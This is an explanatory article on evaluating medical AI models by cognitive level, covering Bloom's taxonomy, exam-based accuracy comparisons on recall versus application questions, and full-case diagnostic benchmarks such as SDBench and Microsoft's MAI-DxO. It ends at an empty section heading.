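# Testing medical AI by cognitive level: recall, application and multi-step decision-making

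## What are Bloom's levels, and how did they reach medical AI testing?

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to judging a piece of work or producing a new one. Teachers have used it since 1956 to plan courses and check what their exams test. In the 2020s, researchers began applying it to large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that respond in words to questions and instructions. One medical version has three levels: recall of facts, application of knowledge to a problem, and decision-making over several steps in a patient's case. It is still unclear whether these are three abilities or one ability at three degrees of difficulty. The answer affects how much a hospital can learn from a high exam score about a model it is considering.

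A group of college examiners first discussed the idea for Bloom's taxonomy at an informal meeting during the American Psychological Association's 1948 convention in Boston. Krathwohl (2002), a member of the original group, recalls in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that Benjamin Bloom of the University of Chicago wanted it to give universities shared banks of test questions, sorted by the goal each question measured, so that the yearly comprehensive examinations would take less work to prepare.

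Sharing works only if examiners mean the same thing by the same goal, and often they did not. Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues (1956), in *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, observe that some teachers wanted students to "really understand" a subject while others wanted them to "internalize knowledge". They ask what a student who really understands does that another student does not, and answer with categories of behaviour that an examiner can observe. They put educational usefulness first among their principles, logical consistency second and agreement with accepted psychology third, and they allow that psychologists might draw the boundaries elsewhere. The volume covers only what they call the cognitive domain. Attitudes and manual skills belong to two other domains, so it does not cover a doctor's bedside manner or skill at feeling an enlarged spleen.

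### The six levels

The original levels, from simple to complex, were knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom and colleagues treated them as cumulative, meaning that a student had to master each level before the next. In 2001 Anderson, Krathwohl and others published a revision that turned the nouns into verbs and swapped the top two. The table follows the revised order and gives an example of each level from diabetes care.

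| Level in 2001 | Name in 1956 | What the student does | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieves something learned earlier | Name the organ that makes insulin |
| Understand | Comprehension | Works out the meaning of a message | Explain in plain words why a lack of insulin raises blood sugar |
| Apply | Application | Carries out a procedure in a given situation | Work out a patient's insulin dose from a standard formula |
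| Analyse | Analysis | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate | Find, from a week of readings, meals and doses, why a patient's sugar drops at night |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then the sixth level) | Judges by criteria and standards | Decide whether a drug trial is sound enough to change treatment |
| Create | Synthesis (then the fifth level) | Puts elements together into a new whole | Draw up a treatment plan for a diabetic patient whose kidneys are failing |

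Two other changes in the revision matter for any test that uses the levels. The first separates what a student knows from what the student does with it, which the old "knowledge" level had combined. The revision classifies knowledge separately into four kinds: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). A medical student who lists the steps of a lumbar puncture is remembering procedural knowledge, while one who performs the puncture is applying it. Recall can therefore involve quite complicated content.

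The other change made the hierarchy less strict. Krathwohl explains that the revised categories may overlap, because teachers use "understand" so broadly. Explaining something, which counts as understanding, can demand more than executing a routine, which counts as applying. For example, explaining why a common drug harms a failing kidney may well take more thought than putting a patient's weight into a dosing formula. In his view, the typical task still gets harder from one level to the next, but a given task at a lower level may be harder than one at a higher level.

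### Lower-order and higher-order questions

Krathwohl reports that when teachers used the taxonomy to sort their goals and test questions, they nearly always found a heavy emphasis on recall. That finding became an argument for writing different questions, and medicine has largely accepted it, at least in official advice. *Test-Item Writing*, a set of rules from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the US licensing examination, says that each question should test application of knowledge, not recall of an isolated fact. It recommends the vignette, a short written description of a patient, as a good basis for questions.

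Few examiners use all six levels. The common shortcut is to divide questions into "lower-order" and "higher-order". Cecilio-Fernandes, Kerdijk and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the level of cognitive processing*, call a question lower-order if it asks students only to remember something or show a basic understanding of it, and higher-order if it asks them to apply, analyse or evaluate it. They acknowledge that application could count as a transitional level but choose to group it with the higher ones. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place in written summative assessment in clinical medicine?* (2014) describes a convention that treats application as intermediate, the two levels below it as low and the three above it as high.

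Medical examiners divided questions into three cognitive levels long before these divisions were used to test AI. A committee sorted the questions in a training examination for orthopaedic surgery into recall, interpretation and problem-solving. Buckwalter, Schumacher and colleagues (1981), in *Use of an educational taxonomy for evaluation of cognitive performance*, then asked trainee surgeons from 20 universities to classify the questions by the kind of thinking they believed they had used. The trainees agreed closely with the committee. This is decent evidence that doctors can recognise what kind of thinking a question requires, though it relies on their own reports of how they thought. Measurement Research Associates, a testing firm, describes the same three types for certification examinations. Recall questions require a fact, interpretation questions require a conclusion drawn from data,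 and problem-solving questions require the candidate to assess a situation and make a decision.

This applies whether or not the answer is chosen from a list of options. In *Solving Not Answering*, Xiromeriti and Newton (2024) describe multiple-choice questions as standard practice for testing higher-order learning in the health professions, but add that staff often need workshops to learn to write the clinical scenarios.

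Exam questions that present a patient usually require more than recall, but so do many questions without one. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues checked 4,800 questions from a test that Dutch medical students sit four times a year. Of the 1,138 questions that presented a patient, 98.1% called for higher-order thinking. That figure is partly a result of the sorting rule, which counted these questions as lower-order only when a student could answer them without using the patient's details. Of the 3,662 questions with no patient, 33.7% also needed higher-order thinking, including most of the ethics questions. One researcher labelled almost all the questions alone, after two had sorted a trial batch of 50 and disagreed about the level of only one.

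### From medical school to AI tests

An early study used Bloom's levels to classify a model's mistakes. Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT's Mastery of Bloom's Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions*, gave 307 multiple-choice questions from a German medical school to OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers then read its explanations for the wrong answers and assigned each flaw to one of the levels. In one case, GPT-4 diagnosed somatisation disorder (recurring physical complaints without a physical cause) in a man who had been unwell for ten months. GPT-4 had left out the official requirement of two years, so the researchers classed the flaw as a failure to remember. Of 68 flaws, 52 fell under "remember" or "understand". This doesn't show that the lower levels were harder for GPT-4, because the count doesn't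 account for how often the questions required each kind of thinking.

A different approach sorts the tasks before the model sees them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, took this route and built a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, around the way a doctor trains. A medical student first picks up anatomy, physiology and the like from lectures and textbooks. During clinical placements the student learns to use that knowledge on simple cases. In residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, the young doctor diagnoses and treats patients under the eye of experienced physicians. Each stage suggested a level of testing:

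- The recall level asks for a fact or a basic understanding of it.
- The application level asks the model to use knowledge on a problem without running a whole case.
- The decision level asks for a series of choices in a patient's case, each of which depends on the ones before.

The fit with Bloom is loose. The recall level joins "remember" to "understand", and the application level has an obvious counterpart. The decision level has none. A doctor working up a patient analyses findings, weighs them against criteria and puts together a plan, which takes in the top three of Bloom's levels at once and a good deal of the lower ones besides. The third level owes more to the hospital timetable than to the 1956 handbook. (Medical schools have other ladders too, such as Miller's pyramid of clinical competence, and whether any ladder taken from human learning suits a machine is a separate question.)

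Such tests draw mainly on examinations and hospital records. Zhou and colleagues use three collections that are widely used in this field.

MedQA contains examination questions from three regions of the world. The relevant ones here are the English-language questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each with five options.

MedMCQA draws on two Indian medical entrance exams, one for the All India Institute of Medical Sciences and the other a national test for postgraduate places. Its questions are also in English, and most have four options. Many are only one line long. One asks at which stage of the malaria parasite's life cycle a certain class of preventive drug acts, and another asks which gene is behind the mineralisation of dentin, the hard tissue beneath tooth enamel. Some questions describe patients, such as a baby who falls ill after being weaned on to sugarcane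 juice and whose symptoms suggest a missing enzyme.

MIMIC-IV is a database of de-identified electronic health records from patients admitted to the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A record can include the history of the present illness, physical examination findings, laboratory and microbiology results, and scan reports. The database contains no questions, so researchers turn a record into a test by holding back most of it and releasing each part only when the model requests it. This creates a full-case test, a simulated case in which the model must ask for findings or order tests before it gives a diagnosis or a plan.

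### One patient, three tests

A MedQA question that Zhou and colleagues reproduce shows how one piece of knowledge can appear in all three kinds of task. The question is about alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disease. People with alkaptonuria lack a working form of homogentisic acid oxidase, an enzyme the body needs to finish breaking down the amino acid tyrosine, so homogentisic acid builds up. It darkens urine that is left standing, and over the years it settles in cartilage and damages the joints.

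As a simple recall question, the item would be "Which enzyme do people with alkaptonuria lack?" A model would only have to name the enzyme, with no patient details to consider.

The MedQA version is a vignette about a 25-year-old man whose left shoulder pain began three years ago and has steadily worsened. He has no fever, morning stiffness or history of injury to the joint. After reading some further details, the test-taker must choose which of five enzymes the man most likely lacks. Neither the question nor the options include the word "alkaptonuria", so the direct route to the answer has two steps, from symptoms to disease and from disease to enzyme. Examiners often use this form. A question-writing guide from the Medical College of Wisconsin lists "which of the following is deficient?", followed by a set of enzymes, among its standard templates.

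In a full-case test with the same man, the model starts with only his account of the pain. It can request a physical examination, blood tests or an X-ray of the shoulder, and each result should affect what it requests next. A urine test for homogentisic acid would confirm alkaptonuria, but the model has to choose it without a list of enzymes to suggest a metabolic disorder. A model that can name the enzyme when asked about alkaptonuria might still never order that test.

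The middle version is hard to assign to a single level. Under the Dutch rule it is a higher-order question, because a student has to reason from the patient's details. Zhou and colleagues put it at the recall level, along with every other question they take from the two examinations, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. But US examiners are told to write questions that test application, so a high score at the "recall level" may already reflect some application. Results from different studies therefore cannot be compared until it is clear at which level each study placed its vignettes.

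The disagreement over labels does not resolve the main worry about exam scores. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with elaborate prompting, close to the level of human experts, but that score alone cannot show whether it could also work out which tests a patient needs. Zhou and colleagues criticize most medical benchmarks for testing only one level and argue that testing should cover all the stages a doctor passes through. In its strongest form, the claim is that recall, application and multi-step decision-making each need a separate test, because a single score hides which of them a model can do.

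The second half of that claim needs more support than the first. Three tests are worth running if models with equal exam scores perform differently on the later tests, for example if one orders the urine test and the other sends the man home with painkillers. If every model that did well on bare facts also did well with patients, and the models ranked in the same order on both, a cheap exam could replace an expensive simulation and the two extra tests would add little.

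## Do AI models do worse on exam questions that ask for more than recall?

An easy way to check whether recall and application are separate abilities is to sort one exam's questions by Bloom level and compare a model's accuracy on the lower-order and higher-order questions. Subject, format and house style stay roughly constant, so a large drop on the higher-order questions would suggest that the model has learned facts it cannot apply. Models from 2023 were less accurate on the higher-order questions, mostly by less than ten percentage points, but several later models show no drop.

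### Accuracy within one exam

*Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 1,956 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from a practice bank for American neurologists, and the researchers left out any that needed an image or depended on an earlier question. GPT-3.5 answered 71.6% of the lower-order questions correctly and 62.7% of the higher-order ones. GPT-4 scored 88.5% and 82.0%. Each category had roughly a thousand questions, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

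Human users of the same question bank averaged 73.6% on the lower-order questions and 73.9% on the higher-order ones. People found the two kinds about equally hard, so the models' drop needs another explanation, which may be length. The questions that the models got wrong were longer on average than those they got right, while human users did very slightly better on long questions. Higher-order questions tend to be longer because they include vignettes, so some of the models' apparent trouble with application may have been trouble with long text. Schubert and colleagues did not adjust for length when they compared the two levels, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

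The gap was smaller in a Brazilian study. Souto, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, used 1,041 Portuguese-language questions from the exams that general doctors sit to win a residency place. One education researcher sorted the questions by level without seeing the models' answers. GPT-4, tested in 2023, scored 4.1 percentage points lower on higher-order questions than on lower-order ones, and its successor GPT-4o, tested a year later, scored 2.5 points lower. Souto and colleagues describe both models as better at lower-order questions, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the pattern did not hold in every field. In internal medicine, GPT-4o scored 93.3% on lower-order questions and 83.0% on higher-order ones, but in surgery and paediatrics it did slightly better on the higher-order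 questions.

The same team then gave the 92 questions that both models had failed to three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three did better on the higher-order questions than on the lower-order ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 63.5% of the higher-order questions and 40.0% of the lower-order ones, and o3 solved 59.6% and 32.5%. This would make sense if extra working can repair a faulty inference but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. However, the sample is small, with 52 higher-order and 40 lower-order questions, and includes only questions that the older models had failed. The team did not test the reasoning models on the other 949 questions, so their gap on the whole exam is unknown.

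In the most recent comparison, *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026), neurologists wrote 107 new questions, so the models could not have learned the answers from an existing question bank. Two specialists labelled each question's cognitive level and settled disagreements by discussion. Eight models and 16 neurology residents at a Texas hospital then answered the questions. The table compares the results with those from the two earlier exams.

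| Exam | Who answered | Lower-order (%) | Higher-order (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US neurology question bank | GPT-3.5 | 71.6 | 62.7 | −8.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 88.5 | 82.0 | −6.5 |
| | Human users | 73.6 | 73.9 | +0.3 |
| Brazilian residency exams | GPT-4 | 83.4 | 79.3 | −4.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 87.2 | 84.7 | −2.5 |
| New neurology questions, Texas | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 47.4 | −12.6 |
| | Claude 1 | 66.0 | 47.4 | −18.6 |
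| | Bard | 56.0 | 52.6 | −3.4 |
| | Gemini 1 | 42.0 | 36.8 | −5.2 |
| | GPT-4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | +0.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 82.5 | +2.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 72.0 | 82.5 | +10.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 82.0 | 86.0 | +4.0 |
| | Residents | 66.4 | 63.5 | −2.9 |

Within each exam, OpenAI's newer models lose fewer points on higher-order questions than its older ones, and in Texas the four strongest models lose none. This suggests that the earlier drop has gone, but it doesn't show that these four are better at application than at recall, because the Texas set has only 50 lower-order questions and 57 higher-order ones. One question is worth about two points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten points in either direction.

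Comparing results across the exams is even riskier. GPT-4 took all three, and on questions that asked for more than recall, its score was 6.5 points lower on one exam, 4.1 points lower on another and no lower on the third. OpenAI updated the model over that period, but the exams and the people who labelled the questions also differed, so the size of the gap evidently depends on more than the model.

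The gap also narrows partly because a model near full marks has fewer points left to lose on any kind of question. In the neurology question bank, GPT-3.5 missed 28.4% of the lower-order questions and 37.3% of the higher-order ones, about a third more. GPT-4 missed 11.5% and 18.0%, over 50% more. The gap therefore shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio of errors, and the ratio may well be more useful to a hospital worried about mistakes. The Texas results are better evidence of real narrowing, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 still missed nearly a fifth of the questions there and did not miss more of the higher-order ones.

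### What a small gap says about application

A small gap between scores on recall and application questions is evidence against the idea that models can only recite. When an examiner supplies the patient's details and a list of possible answers, recent models apply their knowledge about as reliably as they recall it. But the examiner has already chosen which findings to mention and included the right answer among the options, so the result covers a fairly guided kind of application.

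A wrong answer to a higher-order question is also ambiguous, because it may come from a bad inference or from a missing fact that any inference would have needed. For example, the somatisation question that GPT-4 failed in the German psychosomatic exam is higher-order by the usual rule, because a student has to apply diagnostic criteria to a particular man. But GPT-4 left out the two-year requirement, which is a plain fact.

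Herrmann-Werner and colleagues often found this kind of flaw. They ran the exam twice, once with a detailed prompt and once with a short one, and classed 29 of the 68 flaws across both runs as "remember" and 15 as "apply". They labelled the flaws, whereas the American and Brazilian studies labelled the questions. An exam score split by question level would hide a recall failure inside a vignette, because the failure would lower the higher-order score.

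GPT-4 also tended to miss the German exam questions that students missed. With the detailed prompt, 90% of students had correctly answered the typical question it got right, compared with about 70% for the typical question it got wrong. Schubert and colleagues saw a similar link in neurology, where both models did worse on the questions that human users found difficult. Yet those users had no more trouble with higher-order questions overall than with lower-order ones. Bloom level is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a question can also be hard for other reasons, such as a rare disease or two options that differ by one detail.

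### Which levels do benchmarks cover?

Comparing questions within one exam requires labeling a few hundred or a few thousand of them, which a researcher can do by hand given enough time. A survey of many benchmarks requires far more labels, so researchers usually have a model assign them.

Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, surveyed 23 general benchmarks this way, in mathematics, programming, common sense and academic subjects. They concluded that most mainly test remembering and understanding. Benchmarks that resemble professional or entrance exams were more evenly spread, with a good share of applying, analysing and evaluating, but hardly any benchmark tested creating. An earlier 2025 mapping by Thomas Huber and Christina Niklaus, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found the same emphasis on lower-order skills and a shortage of questions on the top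 three levels.

Two medical questions from the survey show how the labels work. One asks which vitamin supplies a helper molecule for a particular step in breaking down sugar, and it is labeled remembering. The other asks for a patient's body mass index, given their height and weight. It is labeled applying because the test-taker has to put numbers into a formula, though most people would find it easier than the vitamin question.

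Some of the labels are hard to defend. In one question, a teacher designs a new course for a class, and the test-taker has to choose the description that fits the teacher. One option is a developer of the curriculum. The survey labels this question "creating" because the teacher produces an original plan, but the test-taker only has to recognise a description. By the same reasoning, any medical question about a surgeon planning an operation would count as a test of planning.

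Zhang and colleagues checked their labels against three human experts on a sample of 800 questions and report agreement above 90% in almost every comparison. However, they counted two labels as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart. That is generous on a six-level scale, especially for the distinction that matters most here, between lower-order and higher-order questions. "Understand" and "apply" are adjacent levels, so a question that one judge calls lower-order and another calls higher-order can still count as a match.

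Stricter checks in neurology give conflicting results. Schubert and colleagues compared labels on 400 questions and found that GPT-4 agreed with the investigators on 84.5% of them and GPT-3.5 on 87.0%. Almomani and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The eight models they tested scored between 0.009 and 0.237 against the neurologists' labels. The different measures don't explain the gap, because 84.5% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.7 if both sides had split the 400 questions about evenly. The prompts don't explain it either, since the two teams used nearly the same wording. A model's labels may match one group of doctors well and another hardly at all, which makes them a weak basis for a survey.

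### Is MedQA a test of recall?

The labels matter most for MedQA, because much of the evidence about medical AI comes from it. Zhou and colleagues place the whole benchmark at the recall level. Two other teams used software to sort the same 1,273 MedQA test questions one by one and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied whether telling a model to act as a doctor changes how it reasons. To describe their test questions, they had GPT-4o assign each one a Bloom level, and it put most of MedQA under "remember" and "understand". Yet in the same passage they call MedQA a test of multi-step reasoning and say it is crucial for judging higher-order ability.

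Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, divided questions into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy", which is similar to Bloom's split between lower-order and higher-order, though they didn't use his terms. They trained a small language model on a benchmark whose questions experts had already labeled this way, then used the model to label ten more test sets. Only 32.8% of the questions across all eleven sets were labeled reasoning-heavy, compared with 65.4% of those in MedQA.

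Both teams found that MedMCQA, the Indian collection with many one-line questions, mostly tests recall. They disagree again about the medical and biological questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4o classified many of these as requiring analysis or a higher cognitive level, while the classifier from Thapa and colleagues marked 88.3% as knowledge-heavy. The two selections from MMLU were not identical, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

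Neither sorter is very reliable on a single question. GPT-4o's agreement with the Texas neurologists was low (kappa 0.218). The classifier matched the expert labels on 81% of 100 held-out questions, and a doctor who labelled the same questions independently matched them on 79%. But a formula based only on word count reached 72%. Half of the held-out questions belonged to each category, so guessing would score about 50%, and length alone accounts for about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance. MedQA's questions are long, which may be one reason so many of them were labelled reasoning-heavy.

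Still, examples of such questions make the higher figure for MedQA easier to believe. In one that Thapa and colleagues give as reasoning-heavy, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with narrow pupils, and the question asks for the best treatment. The test-taker has to suspect poisoning by a farm pesticide, which the question never mentions, and then name the antidote. A knowledge-heavy example describes a four-year-old boy with a raised shoulder blade and asks which shoulder movement is likely to be most limited. It also presents a patient, but it names his syndrome at the outset, which leaves little to infer.

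Much of the dispute arises because researchers sort questions by different properties. Zhou and colleagues sort them by the form of the answer. They think the options give clues that let a model pick the most plausible one without fully understanding why it is right, so they rewrite the same questions for their application level. Thapa and colleagues sort questions by what the reader must do to answer them, as medical examiners do. Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCoG*, don't choose between these criteria and describe MedQA as a mixture of questions of varying complexity, which is probably the best short description. About two-thirds of MedQA's questions seem to require some inference from a patient's details, although the exact share depends on a noisy classifier, and all of them are multiple choice.

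Thapa and colleagues also compared accuracy on the two kinds of question and found larger gaps than the single-exam studies did. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on knowledge-heavy questions and 58.5% on reasoning-heavy ones. o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 77.0% and 68.9%. These scores pool eleven test sets that vary widely in difficulty. MedXpertQA, a benchmark designed to be hard, makes up 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and GPT-4o scored 27.7% even on its knowledge-heavy questions. Part of GPT-4o's 14.5-point gap is therefore due to the mix of benchmarks, a problem that comparisons within a single exam avoid.

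A second experiment by the same team is less exposed to this problem because it compares each model with itself on the same questions. The researchers began the model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lost 29% of its accuracy on knowledge-heavy questions and 48% on reasoning-heavy ones. GPT-4o lost 7% and 6%, and o4-mini lost almost nothing on either. Weak models were easier to mislead on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, while the stronger models showed no such difference.

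Scores on MedQA are now too high for a large gap between levels. Zhao and colleagues report a top score of 96.5% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1, which is about 44 wrong answers. Even if all of them were on reasoning-heavy questions, accuracy there would be only about five points lower than on the rest. Leading models have also come close to full marks on Spain's 2026 specialty exams. Researchers can better identify what remains difficult in MedQA by selecting questions that models get wrong. On 100 questions that more than half of a group of models had missed, GPT-4o scored 32% when it answered without working through the problem, compared with 87.8% on the full set. Selecting questions this way guarantees a low score, so the size of the drop means little. But the 100 questions are still multiple-choice items from the same licensing exam, and selecting by Bloom level would not have picked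 them out.

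## What do full-case tests measure, and what does a low score on one tell us?

In a full-case test, the model has to choose what information to gather about the patient, decide when it has enough, and make a diagnosis. An exam question instead supplies selected findings and a list of options. The full-case test is much closer to a doctor's work, but the model can fail in many more ways, and the final score rarely shows how it failed.

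### How a full-case test runs

The model being tested plays the doctor, and a second program holds the patient's record. In the typical loop that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, a case goes like this:

1. The model reads a short opening, often two or three sentences long, that gives the patient's main complaint without revealing the diagnosis.
2. It asks about the patient's history or examination, or orders a specific test.
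3. The second program answers that request and volunteers nothing else.
4. The model uses the answer to choose its next request, and continues until it commits to a diagnosis.
5. A judge compares the diagnosis with the one in the record. Some tests also add up what the investigations would have cost.

End-point accuracy, the share of cases with the right final diagnosis, gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful investigation. Evaluators can also assess how the model reached its diagnosis, for example by adding up the cost of the investigation. Zhou and colleagues do this at their decision level by comparing the tests the model ordered with those in the patient's record.

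### Hospital records and simulated patients

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of this kind. The researchers selected 2,400 patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital records who had abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. They tested only open models built on Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own machines, because the database's terms prohibited sending records to an outside company.

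When the models received all the findings at once, the best one diagnosed 73% of cases correctly, compared with 89% for doctors. When the models had to request the findings themselves, their accuracy fell further. Poor choice of tests cannot explain the gap with doctors, because the models already had all the findings. It may explain part of the further drop, but the models also broke the required format and tried to use tools that did not exist, so some of that drop probably had little to do with medicine. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Running the same cases with and without the search for information is still a good way to measure how the search affects accuracy.

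*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and a group of general practitioners with multiple-choice questions, written patient records and a simulated patient to interview, all in Chinese. The models were generally more accurate than the doctors on the multiple-choice questions. Only the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached the level of doctors with less than five years' experience when asked for a diagnosis and treatment based on a patient's record.

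The models did worst in the interview. A panel of three general practitioners scored how well each model took the patient's history, using criteria that experts had written for the case. The highest score was 55.2 out of 100, by OpenAI's o1-preview, and even the least experienced doctors did better. With one patient who had abdominal pain, o1-preview asked about vomiting and fever but not about how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what set it off. Doctors use those details to tell appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder.

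This is good evidence that the models of the time were weaker at interviewing than their exam scores suggested. However, the panel graded only the questions the models asked. A model that skips half the expected questions may still reach the right diagnosis, and the interview score would not reflect that. DeepSeek-R1, which led in the other two formats, has no interview score because it failed to follow the instructions. It may interview patients badly, or it may interview them well but ignore the rules of the exercise.

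### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with much harder cases, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. It uses 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025 by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms did not improve with antimicrobial drugs. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour.

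The gatekeeper, the program that holds the record, is a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) with access to the whole published case, including the diagnosis. It does not answer vague requests or interpret results, and the doctor must order the exact test to get a finding that would settle the diagnosis.

The gatekeeper also invents plausible results, consistent with the rest of the case, for tests that the published case does not mention. The researchers added this because doctors and models often ordered such tests in early trials, and the reply "Not Available" hinted that they had left the path the original doctors took. A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented, and flagged only eight as possibly problematic. They decided that none of the eight had given away the diagnosis.

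Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or five counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3 about whether five of them were correct. In four of those five, they thought o3's grading was too strict.

The cost rule is meant to stop a model from ordering every available test. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the doctor orders a test. Test prices come from a 2023 list published by a large US health system. This makes questions cheap compared with scans, which rewards a doctor who talks to the patient first.

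Nori and colleagues also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that makes one existing model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks tests to distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

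In October 2026 the team published a new version of the study in *Science*, with results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and a second set of cases from emergency departments. The table gives both versions' main results on the journal cases. The 2026 costs come from a Chinese technology column, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

| Version | Who diagnosed | Correct (%) | Average cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Generalist physicians, no reference materials | 19.9 | 2,963 |
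| | GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | 2,745 |
| | o3 alone | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| | MAI-DxO with o3 | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| | MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| | MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5 | 7,184 |
| 2026 | Generalist physicians with reference materials | 36 | 4,725 |
| | GPT-5 alone | 78.9 | 8,409 |
| | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2 | 5,430 |
| | MAI-DxO on a budget | 80.9 | 2,241 |

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians came from the underlying models. In 2026, it scored 47 percentage points higher than physicians who had reference materials. GPT-5 alone accounted for 43 of those points, and the panel added the other four. In 2025, the panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which could be chance, but weaker models gained a good deal more. With a strong model, the panel mainly saves money. It cut the estimated cost per case by 40% with o3 and 35% with GPT-5.

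MAI-DxO scored 80% on the emergency cases and the physicians scored 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). These patients had more typical illnesses than those in the journal cases. The system did about as well on both sets, but the doctors did considerably better on the emergency cases, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 33.

### Which doctors, and which patients?

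The 2025 comparison tested doctors under difficult conditions. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines, mainly because the published cases are online, so they had to work from memory on some of the most puzzling cases in medicine. The highest-scoring physician got 41% right.

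In the later study, doctors could consult textbooks and the internet. Their accuracy on the journal cases was 36% with these resources and 22% without them. They still worked alone, without a team of specialists. A family doctor would normally refer patients like these to someone else, so the 36% is weak evidence of how often a whole hospital would find the answer. The 47% on emergency cases is probably a fairer comparison, since generalists see such patients more often.

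In 2025, the models attempted all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent. This didn't favour the models, because they tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the rest. That pattern also makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the high scores, because the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

A bigger limitation is that SDBench's journal cases include nobody who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. A model that always suspects something rare has an advantage on these cases but could harm patients in an ordinary clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause. Cost is also only a rough measure of a medical test's other drawbacks, such as pain, risk and a week's wait for the result.

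SDBench also doesn't test how well a model can interview a real patient. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasts exam questions with real practice in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." SDBench cases still begin with a summary, though a much shorter one. One opening gives a man's fever, respiratory failure, scan findings and the exact result of a blood test. Someone who knew how the case ended chose those details. The gatekeeper then answers questions in clinical language, without the difficulties of questioning a patient, who may forget when the pain began, play down their drinking or get annoyed at being asked the same thing twice.

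Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Google has already run a smaller study at the same hospital. According to 凤凰网, 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system in a text chat before a clinic visit, and a doctor supervised every chat in real time.

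### Scoring one step at a time

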